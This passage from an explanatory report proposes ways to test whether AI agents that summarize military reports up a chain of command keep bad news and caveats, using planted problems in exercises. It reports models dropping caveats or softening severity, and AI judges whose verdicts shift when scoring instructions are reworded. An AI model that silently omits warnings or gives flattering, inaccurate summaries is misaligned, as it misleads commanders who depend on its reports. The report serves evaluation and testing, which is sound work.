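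The field also leaves out most entries by the time it reaches the top. If each headquarters forwards only the worst entry it receives, three of the 180 reach the corps commander, one from each division. B Company's entry would have to be the worst of the 60 in its division to be included. Staffs can reduce the loss by adding a count, such as "11 other companies in this division expect to lose a position."

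#### Telling the model its duty

An instruction for a summarizing model might read: "Report every position that a company expects to lose. Keep each stated doubt. If two reports conflict, give both." A list of duties helped most models in RI-Bench keep caveats. It also raised the share of rulings in which agents acting as judges pointed out the planted false statement, from 9 percent to 25 percent.

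The effect can depend on the software around the model. Xie and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 20 especially hard inquiries in two programs for running agents. In DeepSeek's own program, the list of duties raised the share of cited claims that kept a caveat from 32 to 69 percent, but in the other, the share went from 29 to 27 percent. Each figure comes from at most 32 claims, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Still, an army should not assume a prompt that worked in one application will work in another.

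### Planting bad news in an exercise

The most direct way to find where bad news disappears is to plant some and count what arrives. Engineers have long tested computer systems by deliberately introducing faults. Richard and colleagues propose doing this at each handover between AI agents, and RI-Bench planted caveats in a similar way.

Suppose the organizers of a corps exercise write 100 known problems into the company reports. They might get these results:

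| Document | Planted problems it contains | Kept at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | 100 | |
| Battalion summaries | 80 | 80% |
| Brigade summaries | 40 | 50% |
| Division summaries | 36 | 90% |
| Corps briefing | 34 | 94% |

The brigades lose the most bad news, so replacing the division staffs with a better model would achieve little. The organizers should also plant 100 successes. If 70 of those arrive and a smaller share of the planted bad news does, the chain passes on good news more readily than bad.

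The test should be run in exercises, because a false report of a collapsing company in a real war could send soldiers to the wrong place. Scripted reports don't show what company commanders would choose to write themselves. The organizers can measure this by letting commanders write their own situation reports and comparing them with the umpires' record of what happened to each company.

#### What military testing covers now

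Armed forces are buying AI agents faster than they are working out how to test them together. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options. The Department promised "rigorous testing". To see what could support such a promise, Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts.

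They sorted the practices into eight areas, including functional performance, robustness, security and work with human operators. No area is devoted to whether bad news survives between echelons. One of their scenarios comes close, with agents at the strategic, operational and tactical levels exchanging summaries in ordinary language. Standard methods test each component and then its connections, which works when engineers have decided in advance what passes through a connection. Here, one model writes the text and another interprets it, so B Company's warning could be lost between a battalion's model and a brigade's model even if each passed its own tests.

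Richard and colleagues reasoned from documents and did not test any system. They also did not assess how well human supervisors would catch errors. Their study is good evidence of a gap in published methods, though secret programmes may already do more, and it does not show how often fielded systems fail.

### A trial of staffs, models and both together

An army could compare the main arrangements by sending the same company reports through each. One workable design uses a brigade of 20 companies and 30 exercise days, with ten planted problems, ten planted successes and ten planted caveats each day. Each day's reports go through three versions of the battalion and brigade headquarters:

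- officers working without AI
- a model working without officers
- officers who edit a model's draft and can open the originals

All three have the same word limits and deadlines, and no officer sees the same day's reports twice. In the mixed version, the organizers save the model's drafts so they can tell whether the model or an officer removed a warning. They also run the model several times on each day's reports. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating AI agents, which found that the reported effects of seven were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

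People who don't know which version produced a briefing then score it against the list of planted items.

| Measure | What the scorers count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Planted problems missing from the briefing | No mention of the failed resupply |
| Severity | Problems that arrive milder or worse than reported | "Critically low" becomes "low" |
| Caveats | Planted caveats missing, including those lost with the whole claim | "One driver thinks" disappears |
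| False alarms | Problems in the briefing that no company reported, or that it overstates | "May lose the hill" becomes "has lost the hill" |

For severity, the organizers can use pairs of reports that differ in one word, as the radiology study did. At least two people should score each briefing, because RI-Bench's annotators disagreed widely about when a caveat was lost. An AI judge could help with the volume, but people would have to check it, since such judges can change their verdicts when someone rewords the scoring instructions without changing their meaning.

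Briefings can do well on some of the four measures and poorly on others. Suppose the model's briefings contain 270 of the 300 planted problems and 180 false alarms, while the officers' contain 180 problems and 20 false alarms. The model misses far fewer problems, but only 60 percent of its warnings are true, compared with 90 percent of the officers'. To find out which briefings serve a commander better, the organizers can give each one to an experienced officer, ask which three companies should get help, and compare the answers with the umpires' list.

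A further comparison would test whether company commanders filter their own entries more when senior officers can read them. The organizers tell half the company commanders that only battalion will read their entries, and the other half that the corps commander can open them. If the second group reports fewer of the problems in the umpires' record, some of the filtering has moved to the company commanders themselves.

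With 300 planted problems in each version, the trial could reliably detect a difference such as 60 percent of problems reaching the top versus 75 percent. It would probably underestimate softening in war, because officers who know they are in a trial have less to fear from reporting bad news and more reason to be careful.

The results would also go out of date. An agent that remembers earlier work can behave differently a month later, even if nobody has installed a new version. The army would have to repeat a small planted test regularly and after every change to the model or its prompt. With 50 planted problems and a true retention rate of 80 percent, chance can move the result by about 11 percentage points either way, so a small test would detect a sharp drop in retention but not a slow decline.
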